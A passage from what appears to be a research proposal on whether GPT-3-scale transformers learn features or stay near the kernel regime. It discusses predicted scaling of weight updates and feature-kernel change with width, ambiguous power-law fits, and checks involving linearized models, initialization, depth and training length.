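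| Effective updates of the weight matrices in deeper layers | Fall to about a quarter | Stay about the same | Stay about the same |
| Change in the feature kernel | Falls to a quarter or less in every layer | Stays about the same in every layer | Falls for the word vectors but not in deeper layers |
| Advantage over the linearized counterpart in predicting new text | Shrinks towards zero | Remains | Remains |

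The mixture is the most likely result for the GPT-3-style series. Each step should move the word vectors only a tenth as far at the largest width as at the smallest, by the same reasoning as for OpenAI's published learning rates. The effective updates in the deeper layers should grow by a factor of about 1.6 if the weight changes stay aligned with their inputs. If that alignment disappeared, the updates would fall to about 0.4 of their size at the smallest width, which would be hard to distinguish from the kernel prediction of 0.25 without the calibration series. These figures are for single steps, and the total change over a training run could scale differently.

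### Results that would remain ambiguous

An exponent between 0 and ½ would be hard to interpret. Suppose the relative change in activations were 0.45 at width 256 and 0.26 at width 4,096. A power law with r = 0.19, which shrinks to zero in the limit of infinite width, would fit these values. The formula 0.2 + 4/√n would fit them too, but it levels off at 0.2 and therefore implies feature learning at any width. The two curves never differ by more than about 6% within the measured range.

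The two curves differ at infinite width, but this matters less for GPT-3 than for the theory. At GPT-3's width of 12,288, the power law gives a change of 0.21 and the other formula gives 0.24, so under either one the representations of a network that wide would change noticeably. Even under a pure kernel trend, tripling the width from 4,096 to 12,288 would only reduce the change to 58% of its previous size.

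The comparison with linearized counterparts could also be inconclusive. If the linearized models predicted text badly, slow training might be the cause, as in Chizat and colleagues' experiment. The researchers could check whether the loss was still falling and whether kernels taken from later checkpoints learned faster under the same procedure. If the linearized models did almost as well as the ordinary ones, the ordinary models might still have changed their representations without gaining much from it.

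Any extrapolation to GPT-3 depends on the scaling rule. A trend measured under μP applies to a μP network of GPT-3's width, not to the network OpenAI trained. The GPT-3-style series is closer to that network, but OpenAI didn't publish the size of its initial weights. Researchers could run the series twice, once with initial weights that shrink like 1/√n as the width n grows and once with initial weights of the same size at every width, to see whether the answer changes.

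GPT-3 is also eight times deeper than the proposed models and was trained with larger batches on 15 times as much text. A second series of models could increase depth along with width, as OpenAI did, and a few longer runs could test whether the trend with width holds later in training. If it held in both cases, the extrapolation to GPT-3 would be fairly convincing. If the trend changed with depth or training time, settling the question would require training a model of GPT-3's full size by the same recipe and saving its initial weights.
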